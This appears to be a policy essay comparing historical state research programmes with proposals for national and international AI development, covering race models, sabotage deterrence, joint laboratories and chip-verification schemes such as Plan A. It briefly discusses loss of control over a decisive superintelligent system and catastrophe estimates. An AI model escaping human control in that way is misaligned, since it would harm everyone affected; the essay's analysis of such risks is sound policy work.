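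The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator favours formal rules like those for public utilities, such as rules that keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers separate and require providers to treat customers equally. Lockwood objects that a power company can't leave its customers, but an AI company could move to a country with looser rules. A company's threat to move is more believable for its staff and software than for its data centres, which take years to build and need a great deal of electricity.

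*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and laboratory executives, to examine how a national project could succeed or fail. A body supervising AI companies would need much of the same expertise, because it would have to recognise a dangerous capability before release and notice when a company was hiding one. The people best able to do this mostly work for the companies.

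A supervisor would also need something to measure. Pachocki proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and not cross a limit until it understood its models well enough. A supervisor could make these voluntary limits law. But loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could keep making its models more capable without crossing a limit.

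## What past and present state research programmes achieved

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known evidence that one programme can pursue several approaches. Its managers didn't know which methods would work and feared that Germany would get a bomb first, so they paid for several at once.

### Several routes to one bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium had to come from nuclear reactors, and nobody had run one before December 1942. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, asked the scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was. They told him it was correct within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000.

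*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that by 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. The Manhattan Project eventually used three. The table shows these alongside the plutonium route and the centrifuge, which the project abandoned. The costs run to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time, and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

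| Route | Cost of main plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Started late, then did the middle stage of enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Started first, then did the final stage |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Rejected at first, added in 1944 as the first stage |
| Gas centrifuge | No full-scale plant | Army dropped it in January 1944 |
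| Plutonium from reactors | $390 million | Worked, but needed a new bomb design |

By the spring of 1944, neither of the two large uranium plants had produced what the project needed. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, then suggested using thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been studying separately, to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to those plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, gaseous diffusion then raised it to as much as 23%, and electromagnetic separation to as much as 90%.

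This doesn't fit the best-shot rule. If the managers had picked only the best of the three methods, it would have been too slow. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel research missed this because they assumed that a manager tries several solutions and then chooses one. Three rival companies could have signed contracts to process one another's uranium, but each would have had to give up the hope of winning alone. Because the plants had one owner, Groves could rearrange them without such contracts. The episode is good evidence for pooling when partial results can be combined.

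Los Alamos also kept a backup design. Its first choice was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from reactors split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled. A small group had already been working on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around that work within two weeks, and the project tested an implosion bomb in July 1945. Without implosion, the project could still have built a uranium gun bomb, but its plutonium plant would have been useless.

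The project dropped at least one promising approach, the centrifuge. Many scientists at first thought it was the best hope for separating uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*. But the wartime machines used huge amounts of energy and soon broke down, according to the Nuclear Museum. After the war, engineers made centrifuges reliable, and they became the standard way to enrich uranium. Dropping them was probably right for a project with a deadline of a year or two, but a programme that always judged methods by how soon they could deliver would miss some of the best ones.

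RAND economists who studied military research in the 1950s concluded that the value of extra parallel attempts fell quickly beyond three or four. They also thought parallel work suited urgent problems, because with more time a manager could do more basic research first and build fewer expensive plants.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times an early estimate that covered only the years to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and congressional leaders agreed to fund it effectively without limit. A modern programme with the same freedom to change direction might also have as little oversight.

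### Wartime research by contract

Most of the US government's other wartime science was much less centralised. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026), an essay from a US think tank on technology and national power, reports that the Office of Scientific Research and Development spent $536 million on about 2,500 contracts. The office paid universities and companies, covered their overheads and let the scientists run their own work. Its contracts produced the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target, and helped bring penicillin into mass production.

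Researchers also pursued competing ways to produce penicillin. Chemists tried to synthesise it, while other teams worked on growing the mould in large tanks. Almost all of the wartime supply came from growing the mould.

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied how the contracts affected American invention after the war. They compared combinations of place and technology, such as electronics in a particular county, by the share of wartime invention the office had funded. Places with more funding later produced more patents in the funded technologies and gained high-tech firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They think the contracts started clusters that then grew by themselves, as skilled people and new firms moved to where others already were.

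Patents and jobs that move from one county to another add nothing to the national total, so a cluster can look more valuable than it is. But Gross and Sampat also found that American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the office had funded. A state can therefore change the mix of research for decades, which is useful if it chooses well. The effect of the wartime contracts alone is harder to isolate, because the office chose capable laboratories and many of them won military contracts during the Cold War.

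### Apollo and the missing spillovers

The Apollo programme landed people on the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. It cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. NASA compared several routes to the moon and chose one in 1962, before building the spacecraft. Committing to one route was less risky than backing one method of uranium separation would have been, because engineers already understood the physics of spaceflight.

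The government paid for and directed the work, and companies built the hardware. Private contractors accounted for 90% of NASA's workforce in 1965, and universities for only 1.7%, according to a draft by Kantor and Whalley (2023).

Apollo's economic effect is hard to measure because NASA gave money to firms that were already good at the work and might have grown without it. To address this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a space programme needed, regardless of which firms NASA favoured. They then searched US patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills, and followed manufacturing there until 1992.

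*Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that industries with the right skills grew by 35% to 50% compared with others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Ordinary government spending usually raises it by 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The firms grew without becoming much more productive, and the effects were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

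The study could have missed some benefits, because it covers manufacturing, which leaves out most software, and because a discovery that helped every county equally would be hard to detect by comparing counties. Even so, the result weakens the case for justifying a moonshot by its side benefits. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, whereas basic science might have spread further.

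Whalley says people should judge such a programme mainly by how much they value its mission. By that standard, Apollo succeeded if landing on the moon was worth the money. An AI programme could also reach its goal but do little for anyone else, particularly if it kept its results secret.

### The genome race

Of these cases, the human genome allows the most direct comparison of state and market, because a public project and a private company were trying to produce the same result at the same time. Governments began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish in 15 years for about $3 billion. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome in three years.

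The public Human Genome Project first mapped large sections of DNA and then read each one. Celera broke the whole genome into small pieces, read them and used computers to put them back in order. After Celera announced its plans, the public project brought its target forward by two years, to 2003. The two sides announced their first drafts together in June 2000, and the public project met its 2003 target.

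Competition from the company Celera seems to have sped up the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project also helped Celera by posting its data online every day, and Celera used those data in its own draft. We can't tell how long either would have taken alone.

The public project and Celera differed most in what they did with the results. Anyone could use the public sequence, while Celera charged companies for access and restricted what others could do with its data. Celera's control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had been public from the start, and found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

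The gap persisted after Celera's control ended. Scientists tend to build on work they have already started, so a gene they begin studying later can remain less studied for years.

Reading the same genes a second time had some value because only the second reading was open to everyone, although the best-shot rule makes such duplication look like waste. Private ownership does not necessarily hold back later research, since Sampat and Williams found in 2019 that patents on human genes had, on average, little effect on it. A patent publishes the invention, whereas Celera's terms limited access to the data. The secrecy of frontier AI companies is closer to Celera's terms than to a patent.

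### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. It spent more than ¥50 billion, or roughly $400 million, and brought researchers from the country's largest computer companies together in one institute.

The programme's researchers assumed that intelligence would come from logic. People would write down facts and rules, and a computer would draw conclusions from them. For example, given that all birds have feathers and that a robin is a bird, it would infer that a robin has feathers. Since a useful system might need an enormous number of these steps, the researchers designed machines with many processors to work through them at once.

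Japan's Fifth Generation project built its planned logic computers, and one of its programs solved some open problems in algebra. But hardly anyone wanted to buy the technology. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that special hardware for logic was not worth its price, and systems of handwritten rules coped badly with messy real-world problems. In 1992 the trade ministry offered to give the software away. The large advances in AI came later from neural networks, which learn from data instead of following handwritten rules.

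Five companies in Japan's Fifth Generation programme built five different parallel machines, but all five ran the same logic programming language. The extra machines could not help if logic programming was the wrong foundation. The Manhattan Project's backups were more useful because the implosion bomb could work even if the gun-type bomb failed, and plutonium could be produced even if uranium separation failed.

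Private companies made a similar mistake. Several American start-ups sold special computers for rule-based AI in the 1980s, and their market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Britain and the United States also copied the bet, starting large computing programmes partly because they feared Japan's. A small number of researchers kept working on neural networks, some with modest public grants, and this better approach survived because nobody had the power to stop all work on it.

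The US government spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, in 2008 dollars. That is nearly as much as it spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo together, but according to the Congressional Research Service, people have generally seen the energy research as less successful. The government was the customer for bombs and moon rockets, while new energy technologies had to attract private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the government set up to support projects that industry considered too uncertain, had environmental and administrative problems and closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and it lost political support.

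### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). Officials have compared this programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but its purpose is to speed up other science with AI, not to build AGI.

On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department called the response the largest to any funding opportunity in its history. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports more than 5,000 applications, so about one in twenty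 succeeded. The chosen teams still had to negotiate their awards, and the department could cancel them.

Several sums of money appear in accounts of the mission, and they mean different things:

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments across more than 15 federal agencies |
| More than $800 million | Commitments from partners outside the government |
| $293 million | Research funding available through the mission |
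| $60 million | The largest chosen project, on nuclear energy, over three years |

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the total federal commitment. The Department of Energy (2026) puts project funding at $293 million, and MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports the number of projects. Divided equally, the $293 million would come to about $1 million per project. Anthropic spent nearly twice the total federal commitment on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

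The projects cover topics such as fusion, critical minerals, chip design and childhood cancer. Some teams will train specialised models on scientific data, but the programme gets its advanced AI models and software through industry partners, so the government is mainly a customer for frontier AI in this programme. If the mission succeeds, it could increase demand for the models and give the companies that make them more reason to race.

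The Genesis Mission chooses projects in a way that resembles the parallel approach. 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that the first phase lasts nine months and that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of the projects to reach the next one. Starting many small projects and expanding the best is sensible if early results predict later ones. A nine-month deadline would have worked against the centrifuge, and some scientists worry that it is too short for basic research and will favour teams with quick results.

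The mission aims to double the productivity of American science, but success will be hard to measure because scientists can publish twice as many papers without learning twice as much. The nuclear project aims to deliver plants at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, which will be easier to check.

### Public efforts to build frontier models

Europe has gone further towards paying for frontier models. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion of public and private money for up to five "AI gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, enough to train very large models. The plan mainly supplies computing power and leaves companies and researchers to decide what to build with it.

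In a separate European project, OpenEuroLLM, about twenty universities, companies and computing centres are developing open language models for European languages. The project began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. Anthropic, at its rate of spending in late 2026, would spend that much on computing in less than half a day. OpenEuroLLM could still be valuable for languages that American companies neglect, but it has little chance of producing the world's most capable model on that budget.

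China's state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tried to compete on size. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Size was a poor measure of quality, partly because models like Wu Dao 2.0 use only some of their parameters for each answer. By late 2026, China's leading models came from companies such as Moonshot, although the academy had trained people and published methods that others could use.

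### How well the comparison holds

People remember successful programmes better than failed ones. Suppose a government runs 100 large research programmes and 30 succeed. If historians write about 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, a reader will hear of 27 successes and 14 failures and conclude that about two-thirds of programmes work. The cases here were not chosen at random either, and including one well-documented failure does little to correct the bias.

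The two most famous successes, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, also had unusually clear goals. It was obvious whether a bomb had exploded and whether the astronauts had come back. A programme to build the most capable AI would have reasonably clear tests of progress, but one to build safe AGI would not.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had no private rivals. No company was going to build an atomic bomb or land on the moon for paying customers, so a state programme was the only way to get either. The studies of wartime contracts and of Apollo measure later patents and output, not whether private firms would have developed a better radar or rocket on their own. A state programme for frontier AI would have to improve on what companies would have achieved anyway. The genome race is therefore more informative, because it had both a public project and a private one, and having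 both probably produced the best outcome.

A government that decides to take part can also no longer assume that it will be the largest funder. The whole Manhattan Project cost somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money, which is less than Anthropic's computing would cost in a year at its late-2026 rate.

The US government could still choose to spend far more on frontier AI research than Anthropic spends on computing. Apollo took 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the same share today would be around $125 billion. The US has spent on that scale only when it believed that a dangerous rival might reach the goal first.

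## When states are the competitors

A national AI programme would stop the companies inside one country from racing each other, but other countries would still race, and might race harder. In Armstrong's race model, when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. For five companies with an enmity of 0.4, the product is 2. If two governments absorb the companies and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), the product is still 2 and the race is equally dangerous. If the companies' enmity were instead 0.2, and capabilities ranged from 0 to 1, the merger would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

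### The claim that a country must win first

Some supporters of a national programme want it to hold other countries back as well as build AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends combining AI development with offensive counterintelligence to disrupt adversaries' projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out what someone has to believe to favour a race: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, and another country is racing or likely to start. Without the decisive advantage, losing would be much less frightening. Anyone who also thinks the race is morally right must believe the world would be much better off if their side won.

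The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advantage in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find nearly all of its weapons at once, with a plan it could not test beforehand, against an opponent free to use decoys and move its weapons. Fearon thinks even AGI would not make that safe to try. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still attack.

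### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that a race would then be dangerous for the same reasons that make it seem necessary.

If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or by striking data centres and chip factories. It could also keep up by stealing the results. Better security would make theft harder, but that would leave an attack as China's main option.

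The United States could avoid this danger if China had not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres it needs would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to make loss of control more likely. To be decisive, a system would have to overpower rival AI systems as well as armies, which suggests a sudden jump in capability that would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Anyone who did control it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

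The prediction of war is the least certain part. Attacking a nuclear power also threatens the attacker's survival, so a government might prefer to steal what it can and hope the project fails. The argument about loss of control doesn't depend on how a rival responds.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting choice as a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs look like this, with the American payoff first:

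| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 10 rather than 2. If China races, the United States does better by racing, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. There are two equilibria, one in which both countries race and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the second.

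Changing the 2s in the table to 12s would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The United States would then race even if it were certain that China was holding back, and a treaty would need penalties as well as inspections.

With the original payoffs, the United States needs only modest trust. If it thinks China will hold back with probability $p$, it should hold back too when

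$$10p>2p+(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. That depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, the required trust would rise to 50%.

A simple model shows what decides between the two games. Suppose that winning safely is worth $W$, a disaster costs everyone $D$, an AI built in a hurry causes a disaster with probability $d$, and nothing changes if nobody builds it. A country would rather hold back alongside its rival than race alone if

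$$d>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. The formula does not include losing to the rival, because a country that races alone cannot lose. Fear of a rival's victory therefore cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, though people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma often give that fear as the reason.

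The worse losing would be, the more a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of disaster, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each country has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad, that threshold rises to 62%.

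In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that a trust dilemma is only one of four possibilities.

| Situation | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard will | Pauses if the leader will |
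| Subversion | Pauses | Races, hoping to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Preemption is most common when the two states are nearly level, as in the race models for companies. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the American ones, close enough to make preemption a serious possibility. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing as more people come to fear a loss of control.

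### Races with only one runner

A country in a trust dilemma has to judge whether its rival is racing, and governments have been badly wrong about this. *Are you really in a race?* collects several cases.

Scientists who had fled Europe urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money after that decision. The essay suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

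In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States hurried to build its own. In a secret 1961 estimate, American intelligence put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty.

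A similar scare about bombers had occurred a few years earlier. The United States built more than 2,500 while expecting to face hundreds of Soviet ones, but the Soviet Union made only 93 of the model that had caused the alarm, and these could not reach the American mainland. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon closed the American programme, but Soviet officials assumed the United States would cheat, and they ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

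The essay's cases were chosen to illustrate a danger, so they don't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. The essay also mentions underestimates, such as an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the American one. Still, with the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table, a country should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival is racing, and some of the analysts who believed in the missile gap were probably that sure.

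AI is harder to count than missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. The paper, from October 2026, finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A secret American programme could change that, and would also make it harder for China to learn that the Americans had slowed down.

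Sarah Kreps thinks the danger of misjudgement makes the long, ambiguous period before AGI the riskiest, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes developers cut corners. Most of the benefit Kreps describes seems to come from openness, which countries could have without the speed.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader can also give its rival a reason not to compete. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two countries that accumulate AI knowledge until one of them reaches a transformative breakthrough. New research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. In the bargain they study, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays constant, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested.

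If the benefits of ordinary AI advances are large and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the bargain works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three ahead has too little to fear and would stop sharing. Both keep the bargain when the gap is two.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. The gap grows while the laggard does no research, so its threat to rejoin the race weakens and the leader eventually stops paying. A laggard that expects this will never agree to the deal. Sharing knowledge preserves the threat, and in some cases the deal holds even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

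Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft didn't offer this help, and the superpowers added it after other countries objected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them. It is hard to isolate the reason the others haven't, because some also had the protection of a nuclear ally, and there is some evidence that civilian help makes it easier to build a bomb.

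The bargain requires a large concession from the country that is behind in AI, which must let the leader reach the breakthrough first. If that country expected to be defenceless afterwards, it would be very unlikely to accept older discoveries in return, but it might accept a share of the breakthrough itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that sharing enough of the prize removes the incentive to deploy at an expected loss.

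### Deterrence by sabotage

Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. If states expect such a project to fail, they have little reason to start one. The proposal includes steps to make the threat less dangerous, such as agreeing in advance how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

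For this to work, each country must be able to detect a rival's project while there is still time to stop it, and to distinguish it from ordinary AI research. Suppose a rival makes a dash for dominance in one year out of twenty, and an intelligence service detects a real dash 90% of the time but raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years. About 49% of its alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent rival about half the time. The missile gap suggests that the actual rate of false alarms may be higher than 5%.

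Mueller adds that the victim needs to know who attacked. Retaliation deters a missile strike more effectively than it deters sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace. Sabotage is least useful against progress that comes from better algorithms, because algorithms can survive the loss of a data centre.

### A joint laboratory

Countries could instead build the most advanced AI together and agree not to build it anywhere else. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of those negotiations, finds that radical plans of this kind can win broad support. The plan still failed, because the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first.

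Members of a joint AI laboratory would need to know that no member had a secret laboratory elsewhere. They would also need to see what happened inside the shared one, including who could copy or instruct the models. The country that hosted the computers could seize them, so members might divide the chips among several countries, with none holding enough to continue the research alone.

A joint laboratory would also have the weakness of a single national programme, but on a larger scale, because one management could reject a good idea for the whole world.

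### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing. Developers publish their frontier research, so dozens of companies around the world catch up.

Under the checks described in *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The plan estimates that they would find 98.5% of the chips. It assumes that a cheating government would hide the other 1.5% and use them to train the most dangerous AI it could, and estimates that the government would then need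 more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal between two countries. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy computing power built under it, in some cases with kill switches that the rival controlled, so neither country could use the deal to stockpile chips for a later race.

Chips are the natural thing to inspect because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, inspectors can measure computing power and few companies have much of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that checking data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost under $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more.

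*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would record a data centre's network traffic and check random samples of it on isolated machines. Random checks can catch large violations even if they cover only a small share of the traffic. If inspectors examine one record in a thousand and a forbidden training run produces 5,000 records, the chance that they examine none of those 5,000 is less than 1%.

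Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful that arms control suits AI. Unlike a missile silo, which has no civilian use, the same AI can serve a bank or an army, so inspectors who saw enough to check it might learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading countries and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Plan A is meant to limit the problem by publishing research from training centres and keeping customer-serving centres private. But developers also run models repeatedly to generate training data, which can look much like serving customers from the outside.

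Even good inspections may not support a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a country six months behind the leader. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. Both countries' computing power keeps growing, so after 24 months it would need only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

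| Terms of the pause | How long both countries would keep to it |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| With matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| With monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| With monitoring at twice the cost | Not at all |

Plan A would pause AI at the level of top human experts for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures rest on assumed national payoffs and apply to a cheater with far more computing power than 1.5% of a country's chips. In the same model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1.5% of the chips would do its own research at about 12% of full speed. The pause could last much longer if inspectors confined cheating to that share and the hidden stock of chips did not grow.

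Plan A's openness would help many companies reach the frontier. This would reduce the fear that one country will dominate, but it would also give each country less time to react to cheating. A follower that is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader.

The plan's supporters accept that no deal would last forever, partly because better chips and algorithms would eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI at a small hidden site. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

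| Arrangement | What each country must be able to see | What could bring it down |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A rival's dash for dominance, early enough to stop it, and who carried out any attack | False alarms, or progress that needs few chips |
| Joint laboratory | Secret laboratories elsewhere, and who copies or commands the shared AI | Disagreement over who gives up its advantage first |
| Plan A | Where nearly all chips are, and whether they are training new models | Hidden chips, better algorithms, or too little time to respond |

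### Where governments stood in late 2026

No major power had proposed anything as strict as Plan A. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could build some of the trust that a later limit would need.

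China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A government that believed this would have reason to prefer mutual restraint, but a government that intended to race could publish the same essay.

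The United States has concentrated on staying ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September does not limit the speed of AI development. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including centres outside China.

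The chip rule could help or hinder a later agreement. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's research gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, which makes a pause easier to sustain. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that gets too far ahead may lose interest in a bargain, and the follower may keep racing.
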